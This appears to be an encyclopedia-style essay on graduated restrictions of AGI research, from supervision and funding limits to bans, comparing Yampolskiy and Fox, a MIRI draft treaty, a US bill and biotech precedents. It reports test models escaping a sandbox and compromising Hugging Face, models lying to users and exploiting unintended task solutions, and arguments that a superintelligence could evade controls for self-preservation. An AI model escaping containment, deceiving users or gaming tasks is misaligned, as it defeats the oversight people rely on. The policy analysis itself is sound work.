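# Graduated Restrictions on Artificial General Intelligence Research: Supervision, Funding Limits, Bans and Proportionality

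## What graduated restriction means and where the idea came from

Graduated restriction is a way of governing research that could lead to artificial general intelligence. Authorities would apply increasingly severe measures, from supervising researchers, to limiting their funding, to banning the research partly or completely. The idea in this form comes from Yampolskiy and Fox's *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), written when most academics did not regard such systems as a serious threat. The idea has since reached legislatures. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US bill that includes both a pause and a permanent ban, though it is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

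### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as people, including tasks it wasn't built for. Narrow AI works in a single domain, such as chess or spellchecking. Mark Gubrud introduced the term AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel.

Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences matter once a law depends on them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as a system that can match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores systems on ten equally weighted components of human cognition. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do almost any cognitive task humans can do. No single well-educated adult can do all of those tasks, so a machine could meet the first definition years before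 the second.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think AGI would probably come first. Their draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is meant to stop development before anyone builds an AGI able to do AI research, because they fear such an AGI could quickly produce ASI. Rules aimed at superintelligence often cover AGI too. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, counts a system as superintelligent even if it only has to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which many people would call AGI.

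Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system, measured in single arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

A government can restrict research, training or deployment separately. Training is the large computation that produces a model, and deployment puts the model into use. Research is the search for better methods. It can raise what developers call algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute produces, so a limit on training weakens over time if research continues. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives this as the main reason to restrict research, since progress would continue through algorithms and data if governments controlled only compute. The 2025 draft treaty, by contrast, would require companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic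 to stop frontier research but let them keep serving their existing models.

Most proposals separate capabilities research, meant to make systems more capable, from safety research, meant to keep them within human intentions and control. Scher and colleagues use "restricted research" to cover both controlled research, which may go ahead under monitoring, and banned research. Scher later narrowed the term to banned research. The broader sense suits a graduated scheme better because most of its steps fall short of a ban.

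### The argument for restriction, and the denial

Advocates of restriction start from how developers make AI systems. A training process sets the billions or trillions of numerical weights that determine an AI's behaviour, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can adjust those weights to give the system a chosen goal. A capable system might therefore pursue something its makers never intended. It could do great harm without being hostile, since extra resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal, as Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) explain in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*. They add that it is not enough for some AGIs to be safe. A single powerful system with the wrong goals may be enough for catastrophe, and one developer's care does not prevent another's carelessness, so the argument supports general rules for all developers. Recent events partly support these concerns.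 MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule on public release would not have covered this accident, because it happened during testing. The claim that far more capable systems would cause extinction still rests on argument and expert opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at everything.

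Sceptics dispute this reasoning on several grounds. Some of those cited by Sotala and Yampolskiy, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, thought AGI was remote. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann argued that ethical concern is too scarce to use on unlikely futures. Blay Whitby saw no reason why an AGI would want to act against people, and noted that the cleverest humans have not consistently ended up in charge. The physicist David Deutsch argued that human minds are already universal reasoners, so a superintelligence could not be different in kind. A more recent paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way and finds the common definitions of AGI inconsistent. If that is right, a law that takes effect at "AGI" has no fixed trigger, however dangerous the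 systems may be. The objections about motive and about the concept of AGI do not depend on dates. The objection that AGI is remote does, and it has weakened most with time, since it dates from 2014 or earlier and Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research fall between 2028 and 2033.

### Yampolskiy and Fox's proposal

Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Joshua Fox was a research associate of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their main aim in the paper is to found a discipline of "AI safety engineering", which would build machines whose goals stay favourable to people through thousands of rounds of self-improvement. Regulation is a side issue in the paper.

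Yampolskiy and Fox turn to restricting research because they have little trust in controlling a superintelligence once it is built. They argue that a machine more intelligent than its makers could get around any rule on its behaviour, and that promises of reward or threats of punishment would not influence it. They discuss sealing such a machine in isolated hardware but call this a stopgap. If control of a finished superintelligence is unreliable, it is safer to intervene earlier, during the research.

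They argue for this from precedent in a section headed "Unconstrained AI Research is Unethical". The law already bans or restricts medical and psychological experiments that may harm their subjects, and moratoriums cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because of the harm they could do to humanity. AGI research could be unethical for both reasons. True AGIs could solve every kind of problem and improve their own design, so they might outcompete people in every domain, and humanity would die out if it lost the resources it needs to survive. An AGI modelled on the human mind might also feel pain, which would make various experiments on it unethical.

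Two institutions serve as models. The first is the institutional review board. These boards have vetted university research in the medical and social sciences since the 1970s, and Yampolskiy and Fox credit them with real influence on experimental practice despite criticism and limited formal power. The second is the Asilomar conference, which in 1975 set standards for laboratory containment in work on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) and prohibited some experiments, such as the cloning of pathogens. Yampolskiy and Fox maintain that scientists have largely kept to those rules, even though breaking them could have brought a competitive edge. Both claims of success need more support, since each gets only a sentence and the paper cites no evidence of compliance in either case.

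Under the scheme, a team of AI experts trained in the ethical questions that advanced AI raises would evaluate every research proposal. The team would decide whether the work was narrow AI, which Yampolskiy and Fox consider "certainly ethical", or might lead to a full, flexible AGI. Work that might lead to AGI should face "appropriate measures, ranging from supervision, to funding limits, to a partial or complete ban". Yampolskiy and Fox would encourage safety research on AGI designs, provided its risks are not out of proportion to its possible benefits, so the team could still turn down a safety project that involved building something dangerous. The scheme considers a project's benefits only in the case of safety research.

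Yampolskiy and Fox cover all of this in one paragraph, listing the measures without a rule for choosing among them. They do not say what finding would justify supervision and what would justify a ban, who would appoint the experts, or what would happen to a developer who submitted no proposal. The last omission matters more now than it did in 2013, because the review board is a university institution and the developers Scher considers most likely to carry out banned research are companies.

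### Other responses to the same risk

Sotala and Yampolskiy placed the scheme among the alternatives. Yampolskiy wrote half of both papers, so the survey is no outside judgement on his proposal, but it covers the field widely and gives opponents room. Besides technical methods for making AGI safe, it distinguishes five things that society could do:

- do nothing
- integrate AGIs into society through law and trade
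- regulate research
- enhance human abilities, for instance by copying minds onto computers
- relinquish the technology

In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that doing nothing makes sense only to someone confident of at least one of four things: that AGI is very remote, that it carries no major risk, that little useful work is possible yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. They think none of the four deserves such confidence. They also think integration fails because somebody has to enforce the law against powerful AGIs, and ultimately only other, safe AGIs could do it. Enhancement, in their view, might provide more time.

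The heading "regulate research" covers review boards, international surveillance to catch secret projects, and funding for safe AGI, although John McGinnis proposed such funding as a replacement for regulation. The proposed boards include Richard Posner's federal risk board, Grant Wilson's treaty body of experts, and Yampolskiy and Fox's version. The principle of differential progress connects boards with funding. It means speeding up work that reduces risk and slowing down work that increases it. Yampolskiy and Fox's scheme applies this principle by restraining AGI research and encouraging safety research. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that it is often unclear whether a piece of work reduces or increases risk. Better communication networks, for example, might give a dangerous AGI more machines to reach, or might make those machines harder to attack.

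Relinquishment means giving up the research that could lead to AGI, or at least the most dangerous parts of it. Most writers covered by the survey reject giving up all of it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would ban some dangerous aspects of a technology and let general work on it proceed.

In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy are "generally supportive of regulation, though the most effective regulatory approach remains unclear". They reason that states have brought many technologies under international rules and that an AGI arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They conclude more cautiously that regulation could "somewhat reduce" the risk but might be infeasible in practice, and that the primary solution is to fund research into safe AGI. They reject relinquishment as not viable because no general, multi-use technology comparable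 to AGI has ever been given up permanently.

These two verdicts apply to different parts of Yampolskiy and Fox's scheme. The survey classes the whole scheme as regulation, including the bans, but a complete ban on AGI research is hard to distinguish from the outlawing of AGI that the survey rejects a few pages later. The survey therefore supports the lower steps but not the top one, considered by itself. A partial or temporary ban falls somewhere between, since an objection to giving up a technology permanently has less force against a pause.

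### The steps from supervision to ban

"Graduated" can mean that restrictions vary by project or that they tighten for everyone over time. For Yampolskiy and Fox, a board reviews each project and chooses a measure to fit it. Scher and colleagues include a plan that tightens the rules in stages, from present conditions to their full treaty. The two approaches can be combined, as in that treaty, which would leave small training runs unrestricted, require approval for medium-sized ones and forbid the largest.

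Current proposals add steps that the 2013 paper did not name, chiefly limits on compute and temporary pauses. Several act on training or deployment, so they restrict research only indirectly. The mildest current measure is a US executive order of June 2026, which created a voluntary process for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before public release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes. It is also the only example in the table that a government has adopted. The rest come from a draft treaty that no state has signed and a bill that Congress has not passed. The funding example fits imperfectly because its bar on money accompanies a ban, whereas Yampolskiy and Fox listed funding limits as a separate measure.

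| Step | What it limits | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary supervision | Nothing directly; officials can see a model before the public does | The US executive order of June 2026 on sharing models before release (ExecutiveGov) |
| Supervision with approval | Work that lacks permission or escapes monitoring | Approval and monitoring of training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, in the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues |
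| Funding limits | Money for a line of research | The same treaty's bar on funding prohibited research |
| Compute cap | The size of any training run | The same treaty's prohibition of training above 10^24 FLOP |
| Pause | Advanced development, until stated conditions hold | The halt in Sanders and Casar's bill until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place |
| Partial ban | Specified lines of research, while other AI work continues | The draft treaty's prohibition of research that advances toward ASI or would undermine verification |
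| Complete ban | Any development or deployment of the forbidden kind of system | The permanent prohibition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill |

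## Deciding which research to restrict

A graduated scheme applies different measures to different projects, so regulators first have to sort the projects. They could do this by experts' reading of a proposal, the researcher's stated aim, the compute used in training, the measured capabilities of the finished system, or the system's general properties. The choice affects how early they can act, since they can read a proposal before work begins but can only test a model once it is at least partly trained.

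### Expert judgement of a proposal

Under Yampolskiy and Fox's scheme, reviewers ask whether a project "may potentially lead" to a full AGI, which is a low bar because a possibility is enough. Other boards in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey would apply different tests. Posner's board would forbid a project that created an undue risk to human survival, and Wilson's experts would have to find a "reasonable level of concern" about a kind of research before states had to regulate it. A panel can weigh details that no formula includes, and can recognise general AI work even when its title is modest.

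Deciding which research to restrict is difficult because reviewers have to predict where it will lead. Google researchers presented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017 as a method for machine translation, and a panel might well have classed it as narrow. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that expertise in AI helps in forecasting AGI, since experts disagree widely and get no quick feedback on their forecasts. Reviewers would also lack feedback, because they would rarely learn whether a project they refused would have led to something dangerous. Expert review is also slow because specialists have to read every proposal, including the many harmless ones.

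### The researcher's stated aim

A law could instead restrict research according to what researchers say they are trying to build. The blogger tsvibt, who claims no knowledge of policy, suggests in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* making it illegal to write an AGI, to conspire to write one, or to pay someone whose job description explicitly mentions making one. This rule would be easy to apply and would immediately cover the leading developers. The physicist Anthony Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with the specific goal of developing AGI. The rule would not affect a biologist training a model on protein data.

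Companies could evade such a rule by rewriting their job descriptions, so it would mainly punish those that are open about their work. It would also miss researchers who advance general AI without meaning to. tsvibt expects even a law that can be evaded to slow the work, because researchers like to publish and want society to approve of what they do. That seems more plausible for academics than for a company whose investors expect AGI.

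Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits counts as trying to create ASI, whatever their stated purpose, so no proof of intent is needed. The draft is also meant to prevent people from creating ASI by accident, since nobody knows where the point of no return lies.

### Training compute

Developers can count compute and estimate it before training starts. The draft treaty sets its training limits in compute, and the European Union's AI Act also uses a compute threshold. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance, so they use compute as a substitute. *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

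A compute rule covers every large training run, whatever its developers say about it. It misses research on better methods, which can proceed through small experiments, and software that makes an existing model more useful without further training. A fixed threshold also weakens as algorithms improve. The rule also covers large models that do only one thing. The draft treaty therefore lets its technical body make exceptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, even above the ceiling. Deciding which activities are safe enough for an exception still requires expert judgement.

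### Measured capabilities

Testing a model measures its danger more directly than counting the operations used to train it, and the result stays meaningful when training becomes cheaper. Sanders and Casar's bill uses a capability standard that compares systems with human performance. The choice of test matters a great deal. On the ten-component score in *A Definition of AGI*, for example, a system could do badly on several components and still be an expert programmer, so a low total would do little to reassure someone who fears AI that speeds up AI research.

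The main drawback of testing is that the result comes late. Keep the Future Human warns against building a system before deciding whether it is unsafe, because a developer who has spent heavily on it will want to use it, and others may steal or leak it. Testing during training helps to some extent. Under the draft treaty, the technical body could request checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) and halt a run if it found worrying capabilities or behaviour. Tests can also be falsely reassuring. Scher and colleagues report that current models sometimes lie to users and exploit unintended solutions to their tasks.

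### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre defines AGI by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A full AGI would have all three at or above the level of the most capable people. He argues that this combination makes humans so effective and would let machines replace them wholesale. A system that lacks one of the three is easier to manage. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a system that only answers questions may be highly capable and general but is passive. A personal assistant might be both general and autonomous, yet too weak to do great harm.

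In Aguirre's scheme, this classification first determines legal liability. Developers of systems with high levels of all three properties would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even when nobody proves them at fault, and in some cases personal criminal liability. Developers could keep ordinary liability, a "safe harbor", by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or that it is safe and controllable enough. Because developers must show this themselves, the state needn't prove that each system is dangerous. Keep the Future Human encourages companies to keep building passive general "oracles", narrow systems, and general systems at human but not superhuman level.

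All three properties are matters of degree, and autonomy can change after the research ends. Another company can add software to a passive model that lets it act on its own, which moves the system out of its safe harbour with no new training. The method is also of little use when a project produces no system. A new training algorithm, for example, has no autonomy or generality to assess, but it may make many later systems more capable.

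### How the MIRI draft agreement sorts research

Scher and colleagues' draft combines several of these methods. Its training rules go by compute, but its research rules, in Article VIII, go by the effect that the work would have. The article restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification, meaning the checks on whether states comply. The draft defines ASI as an AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Restricted research includes four categories:

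- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed
- methods for spreading training across sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components
- designs for more powerful or more efficient AI chips

The chip categories are included largely to aid verification. More efficient chips, for example, let a data centre do the same work with less electricity, which makes it easier to hide. The article also covers approaches to AI other than machine learning, such as designs inspired by the brain, if they seem likely to lead to ASI. Scher and colleagues worry that a rule confined to machine learning would encourage researchers to race ahead with other approaches. They concede that their definition of AI may be too broad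 as a result, and that it needs refining to exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

Article VIII then exempts work on specific applications. Its examples include medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, all of which it encourages. The exemption applies only if the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. A drug company could train a model to predict how molecules bind, but it could not claim the exemption for a better general reasoning system merely because its chemists would use it.

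Research that remains restricted goes to the Research Controls division, part of the treaty's technical body, in which every member state has a representative. The division classifies each activity as controlled or prohibited. States must make controlled research available to the division for review, and they must not assist prohibited research, for example by teaching or publishing it or by providing chips. Article VIII contains no test for choosing between the two classes, so the division has wide discretion.

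Researchers, organisations and states can ask the division to clarify or change a boundary. The head of the technical body can change a boundary immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it. The United States and China would be the Council's first members, each with a veto, so either could keep an emergency restriction from lasting more than thirty days.

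Scher and colleagues use the US National Nuclear Security Administration as a model, since it routinely decides what counts as a nuclear secret. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made data on producing atomic weapons and fissionable material secret by default, even when a private company had created it by accident. Article VIII instead allows research unless it would have one of the forbidden effects. This gives researchers more freedom, but it makes the wording of the categories more important.

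The words "significantly" and "dramatically" in the first category leave a gap for small improvements that add up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Twelve separate improvements of 10% each would produce about that much (1.1¹² ≈ 3.1), though none would be dramatic on its own. In their commentary on the article, Scher and colleagues write that the prohibition must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable. That would close the gap but would also restrict a large part of ordinary machine-learning research.

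### The objection that no clear line exists

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, argue that governments could not separate narrow AI from AGI well enough to regulate it. They had a stake in the question because they were building an open-source AGI themselves, but their argument doesn't depend on that. They accept that narrow AI and AGI differ in kind, but they could not find a rigorous test to tell a narrow system from a "proto-AGI", one that represents dramatic partial progress toward human-level AI. They ask at what level of intelligence a government would ban a conversational search interface, a call-centre chatbot or a house-cleaning robot. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise such tests, but it reached no definite conclusions and recommended a looser kind of evaluation instead.

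Enforcers would face the same problem even with single lines of code. Goertzel and Pitt imagine a hedge-fund programmer who replaces government-approved statistical code with something that learns better, and ask who would stop it. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who favour regulation, also divide narrow AI from AGI only for simplicity and don't assume the division is clean. The point about partial progress is the hardest to answer, because a restriction on research has to apply before anyone has built an AGI, and even a perfect definition of AGI would not identify the research that leads to it.

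tsvibt's reply is that the law already copes with categories of this sort. To convict someone of murder, a court has to decide what the killer intended and whether he reasonably believed his own life was in danger, and insider trading may depend on mental states that are harder still to establish. Authorities would presumably also shut down a company formed to build a nuclear bomb and blow up a city, even if its staff had so far done only theoretical work on a whiteboard. These examples show that courts can judge intent. They help less with partial progress, because everyone knows what a death or a nuclear bomb is, and the whiteboard team has announced its goal. tsvibt concedes that a ban would have to cover a "generalist scientist tool-AI", whose makers could plausibly say that it only thinks and does not act.

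Another reply is that regulators can use a proxy and correct it later. The draft treaty allows for revisions to the compute thresholds, the research categories and the list of approved training techniques that all monitored training runs must keep to. But while regulators can lift an excessive restriction after losing some time, they can't recall a method that researchers have already published. This is a reason to err towards restriction at first, as Scher and colleagues do, although more harmless work will be restricted as a result.

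Aguirre avoids part of the problem by asking for a sharp line only where the law prohibits something outright. He would use prohibition mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and would enforce it through compute limits. Below that line he expects grey areas, which capable institutions would manage case by case.

Today's general-purpose models make the objection stronger in one way. The same model can power a search interface and a call-centre chatbot, and can also write software. Aguirre reported in 2025 that models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had reached parity with typical people across a wide variety of tasks and matched experts in some fields. A narrow product such as a spellchecker may now run on a general model that Yampolskiy and Fox would have sent to the review board, so sorting such products by their use no longer works.

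Aguirre's classification of systems by their properties is also becoming outdated. When he wrote, he could describe existing systems as capable but narrow, general but in need of constant human oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope. The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's test models is hard to reconcile with the idea that general systems need constant oversight to act.

The new models make regulation easier in one respect. In 2012, work on any of a thousand ordinary products might have led to AGI. The most capable general models now come from very large training runs, and Scher and colleagues counted only 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. A regulator can list those without defining AGI. The objection is therefore stronger against laws that take effect at "AGI" than against laws that use a measurable proxy, though the latter also have gaps.

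### Four invented projects

Suppose that a regulator receives four proposals.

1. A university wants to train a model that predicts how proteins fold, using 2 × 10^24 FLOP.
2. Three company researchers want to test a method that would cut the compute needed to train general language models by a factor of ten. They say that they want to save electricity, and none of their experiments exceeds 10^21 FLOP.
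3. A safety group wants to do an interpretability study, which means working out how the numbers inside an existing model produce its behaviour.
4. A start-up wants to connect an existing general model to software that lets it write, run and improve AI code without supervision. It plans no training and says that the product will save programmers time.

The table applies each method separately. Expert judgement uses Yampolskiy and Fox's question, the compute column uses the limits in the draft treaty, and the capability test measures skill at AI research.

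| Project | Expert judgement | Stated aim | Training compute | Measured capabilities | Aguirre's three properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-folding model | Allow | Allow | Forbid, unless exempted | Allow | Allow: narrow |
| More efficient training method | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Allow: test models are weak | Allow: test models are weak |
| Interpretability study | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow: no new system | Allow: no new system |
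| Agent that writes AI code | Restrict | Allow | Allow: no training | Restrict, if it scores well | Disputed |

The compute threshold gives the oddest results, because it stops the protein model, which has no general capabilities, and passes the two projects most likely to speed up general AI. If the new training method worked, a permitted run just under 10^24 FLOP would achieve what used to take almost 10^25. Only the expert panel restricts the method, because at the time of the decision it exists just as an idea and a few weak test models. A test based on stated aims stops none of the four teams, because none says it is building AGI.

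The agent is the hardest to classify under Aguirre's properties. It is autonomous and may be highly capable, but the start-up would argue that it qualifies for a safe harbour because it only writes code. A regulator could answer that the underlying model is general, and that writing AI code is the one narrow skill that could produce systems with every other skill.

The draft treaty does better than compute alone because it also has an article on research. It would restrict the training method under the first category and exempt the protein research under Article VIII, although the university would still need an exception from the training ceiling. It is less clear whether the treaty would restrict the agent, because the first category concerns training methods and the start-up has none, while the commentary refers more broadly to research that advances capabilities. Scher and colleagues accept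 that if AI could automate much of AI development, governments would also have to control the running of models, which would require more invasive measures.

### Research that serves both safety and capabilities

All five methods allow the interpretability study, but its results might also help developers. If the safety group found that large parts of the model contribute little, developers could use the finding to train cheaper models. No one could know when the proposal came in whether the study would produce such a finding.

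Much safety research can also advance AI capabilities. Yampolskiy and Fox propose searching for goals that survive self-improvement, but this work could also teach people how machines improve themselves. They recommend building limited AI systems for experiments, with careful attention to the risks. The problem is sharper for automated safety research, because a system able to do it could probably do capabilities research too. Scher and colleagues describe automated safety research as the goal of a former OpenAI team and a key focus of one at Anthropic. They think a more capable system would have a better chance of solving the safety problems but would also be more dangerous to create.

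People also disagree about which research reduces risk. Goertzel and Pitt recommend developing advanced AGI "sooner not later", before there is enough infrastructure for less ethical developers to build it by brute force. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarize the argument, progress will be slower and more gradual while tools and hardware are primitive. Others whom they cite think that building AGI is dangerous until someone has worked out which designs are safe. Members of a review panel could therefore agree on every technical fact about a faster route to AGI and still disagree about whether it is a safety measure or research to restrict.

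Exempting all safety research would encourage developers to relabel their work, but restricting all of it would stop the research that could eventually make restrictions unnecessary. Article VIII classifies research by its effect and has no exemption for safety research as such, so a safety project that greatly improved training would count as restricted. The controlled class seems the best place for projects that might have this effect, since the work can start and the division can reclassify it as results come in. The draft also requires each state to set up secure channels so that researchers can report accidental discoveries and officials can contain them. The safety group could then report its finding about cheaper training without publishing it, but other researchers couldn't check or build on that part of the work.

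## Supervision: review boards, licences and inspectors

Supervision lets research go ahead under certain conditions. The supervisor may be a committee at the researchers' own university, a government agency that issues licences, or an international body with inspectors. How much a supervisor can prevent depends on how early it learns of a project and whether it can stop it. The hypothetical team with the more efficient training method is a useful test case because its result would be an idea rather than a product.

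### One project from registration to release

The team would first have to register. Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies*, proposed a treaty under which laboratories above a set level of danger would register internationally, give notice of regulated work and open their records to inspectors. He cites as precedent a 2002 US law that requires food facilities to register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). People who run food facilities know that they handle food, but the training team may not think of its work as dangerous. Registration would therefore work better if it applied to whole companies, and any firm that trains large models had to list all its research, harmless or not.

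*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a licensing system in which developers would need permission to train a model, release its weights, or offer it through an API (an online connection that lets customers use a model without holding a copy). Before starting development, they would submit a safety case (an evidence-backed argument that the model would be safe) for review. Mark and Scher base their proposal on three US agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a drug from preclinical research to monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it.

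The nuclear arrangement seems to fit AI best, because a regulator could let a company train a model and later forbid the company to use it. But all these agencies deal with physical products, which they can test. Reviewers of a training method would have only the team's prediction of how well it will work.

They could approve the plan on condition that the team keeps its test models below a certain size, runs them on machines with no outside connection, and limits who sees the code. Mark and Scher compare such isolation to the accident-prevention features that reactors must have. Given the Hugging Face break-in, someone other than the developer should check that the isolation works.

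During the project, inspectors would read experiment logs and interview staff. They would mainly look for departures from what reviewers approved, such as a method expected to produce a modest saving that produces a very large one. Wilson also proposes ethics bodies modelled on US state bar associations, which require lawyers to report serious misconduct by other lawyers. Colleagues would probably hear of a breach long before an inspector did, but they would have more to lose by reporting it.

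Publication is the most important stage for this team because anyone who reads about the method can copy it. Under Wilson's treaty, a body of experts would decide when the danger of publishing outweighed the benefit, and authors would have to remove sensitive details but could publish the rest. This suits a paper on a virus, since an editor can cut the genetic sequence, but a paper on a training method may have nothing left to publish without the method.

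Scientists have sometimes chosen to withhold whole results. Mark and Scher recount how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld papers that could have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One paper contained a measurement showing that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

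Imposing such secrecy on AI researchers would raise a constitutional problem in the US. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before publication, which is lawful only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think courts would probably uphold a licensing system for models, because its procedures protect the applicant. US regulators would therefore have a stronger legal basis for controlling finished models than for controlling the ideas that make them cheap to build.

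Someone also needs the power to stop the work at every stage. Wilson suggests an international court that could issue injunctions and penalties. Stopping the training team halfway would achieve less than refusing permission at the start, because several people would already know that the method works and could take that knowledge to another employer.

### Posner's board and Wilson's treaty

Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, proposed his catastrophic-risks board in the book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). According to *The Big One*, Parson's 2007 review of the book, Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they would need decades of scientific progress, and concentrated on asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism. Sotala and Yampolskiy likewise report that he thought dedicated work on AGI could wait while people gathered information.

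Posner's cost-benefit analysis of a particle accelerator suggests how the board might reason. When Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States started a new collider in 2000, there was concern that it could produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert all the matter on Earth into a small, dense sphere. By Parson's account of the figures, the collider was worth about $400 million over its life before accounting for this danger. Posner valued the loss of the Earth at $600 trillion and put its probability at 1 in 10 million a year. The expected loss was therefore $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years after discounting, which reduced the collider's value to minus $100 million.

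Parson then changes only the risk estimate, using the upper limit of 1 in 500 million a year from the European laboratory CERN. This cuts the expected loss to about $10 million and makes the collider worth building. A board using this method could therefore defend either answer. Parson expects such decisions to be settled by a conflict between prudence and the pursuit of knowledge, with the arithmetic constructed afterwards to justify them. AGI would be even harder to assess because it has no natural record to draw on. The collider teams could at least point to the Moon, which has survived without a shield against cosmic rays.

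Wilson's experts could act on much weaker evidence, because they would need only a reasonable level of concern. States might then have to suspend the research, and its supporters would have to rebut the concern to continue. If nobody could estimate the probability of harm, the experts would consider the worst case and require precautions of modest cost. Wilson's example is an approved failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons.

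The treaty also allows more graduated responses than Posner's board, which would either forbid a project or let it pass. Wilson's experts could choose among reporting duties, permits, laboratory safety rules, liability and total bans. They would include lawyers, officials and civil society representatives as well as scientists, and would have to invite public comment before major, non-urgent decisions. Member states could overrule them by vote.

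For AI, I would combine parts of the two designs. Posner's board would examine the training team's project only if somebody had already listed training efficiency as a dangerous area, whereas Wilson's experts would assess the technology itself and could cover every team at once. But the United States could create Posner's board with a single statute, while Wilson's treaty needs wide agreement among states. Wilson wants it to be global because researchers can move. Richard Seed, a physicist who hoped to be the first to clone a human, threatened to go to Mexico or Japan if the United States banned cloning. A national agency that used Wilson's test and his range of measures would be quicker to set up than a treaty, but it would not stop researchers from moving abroad.

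### Graded containment after Asilomar

The closest working model comes from biology. In 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The Asilomar meeting of February 1975 replaced this pause with the principle that containment should increase with the suspected hazard. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the principle into detailed guidelines in 1976.

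The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, which required little more than good laboratory practice, to P4, which required a sealed laboratory for the most dangerous work. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines also prohibited a few kinds of experiment. A committee at each institution oversaw local work, and a national committee advised the NIH on rules and difficult cases.

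Tests then suggested that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was unlikely to spread or cause disease, and the feared accidents did not happen. In response, the NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most experiments needed only local review or none. Later versions of the guidelines sort experiments largely by who must be notified or give approval before work starts. The right-hand column below is only an illustration of how an AI regulator might copy this arrangement.

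| When work may start | Example from biology | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| After the local committee and the NIH director approve | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to control it | A training method that might cut compute tenfold |
| After the local committee approves | Using a dangerous pathogen as the host for new DNA | An agent that writes and runs AI code unsupervised |
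| At once, with notice to the local committee | Creating certain genetically modified rodents | An interpretability study of a leading model |
| At once, without notice | Much routine work in weakened *E. coli* | A spellchecker |

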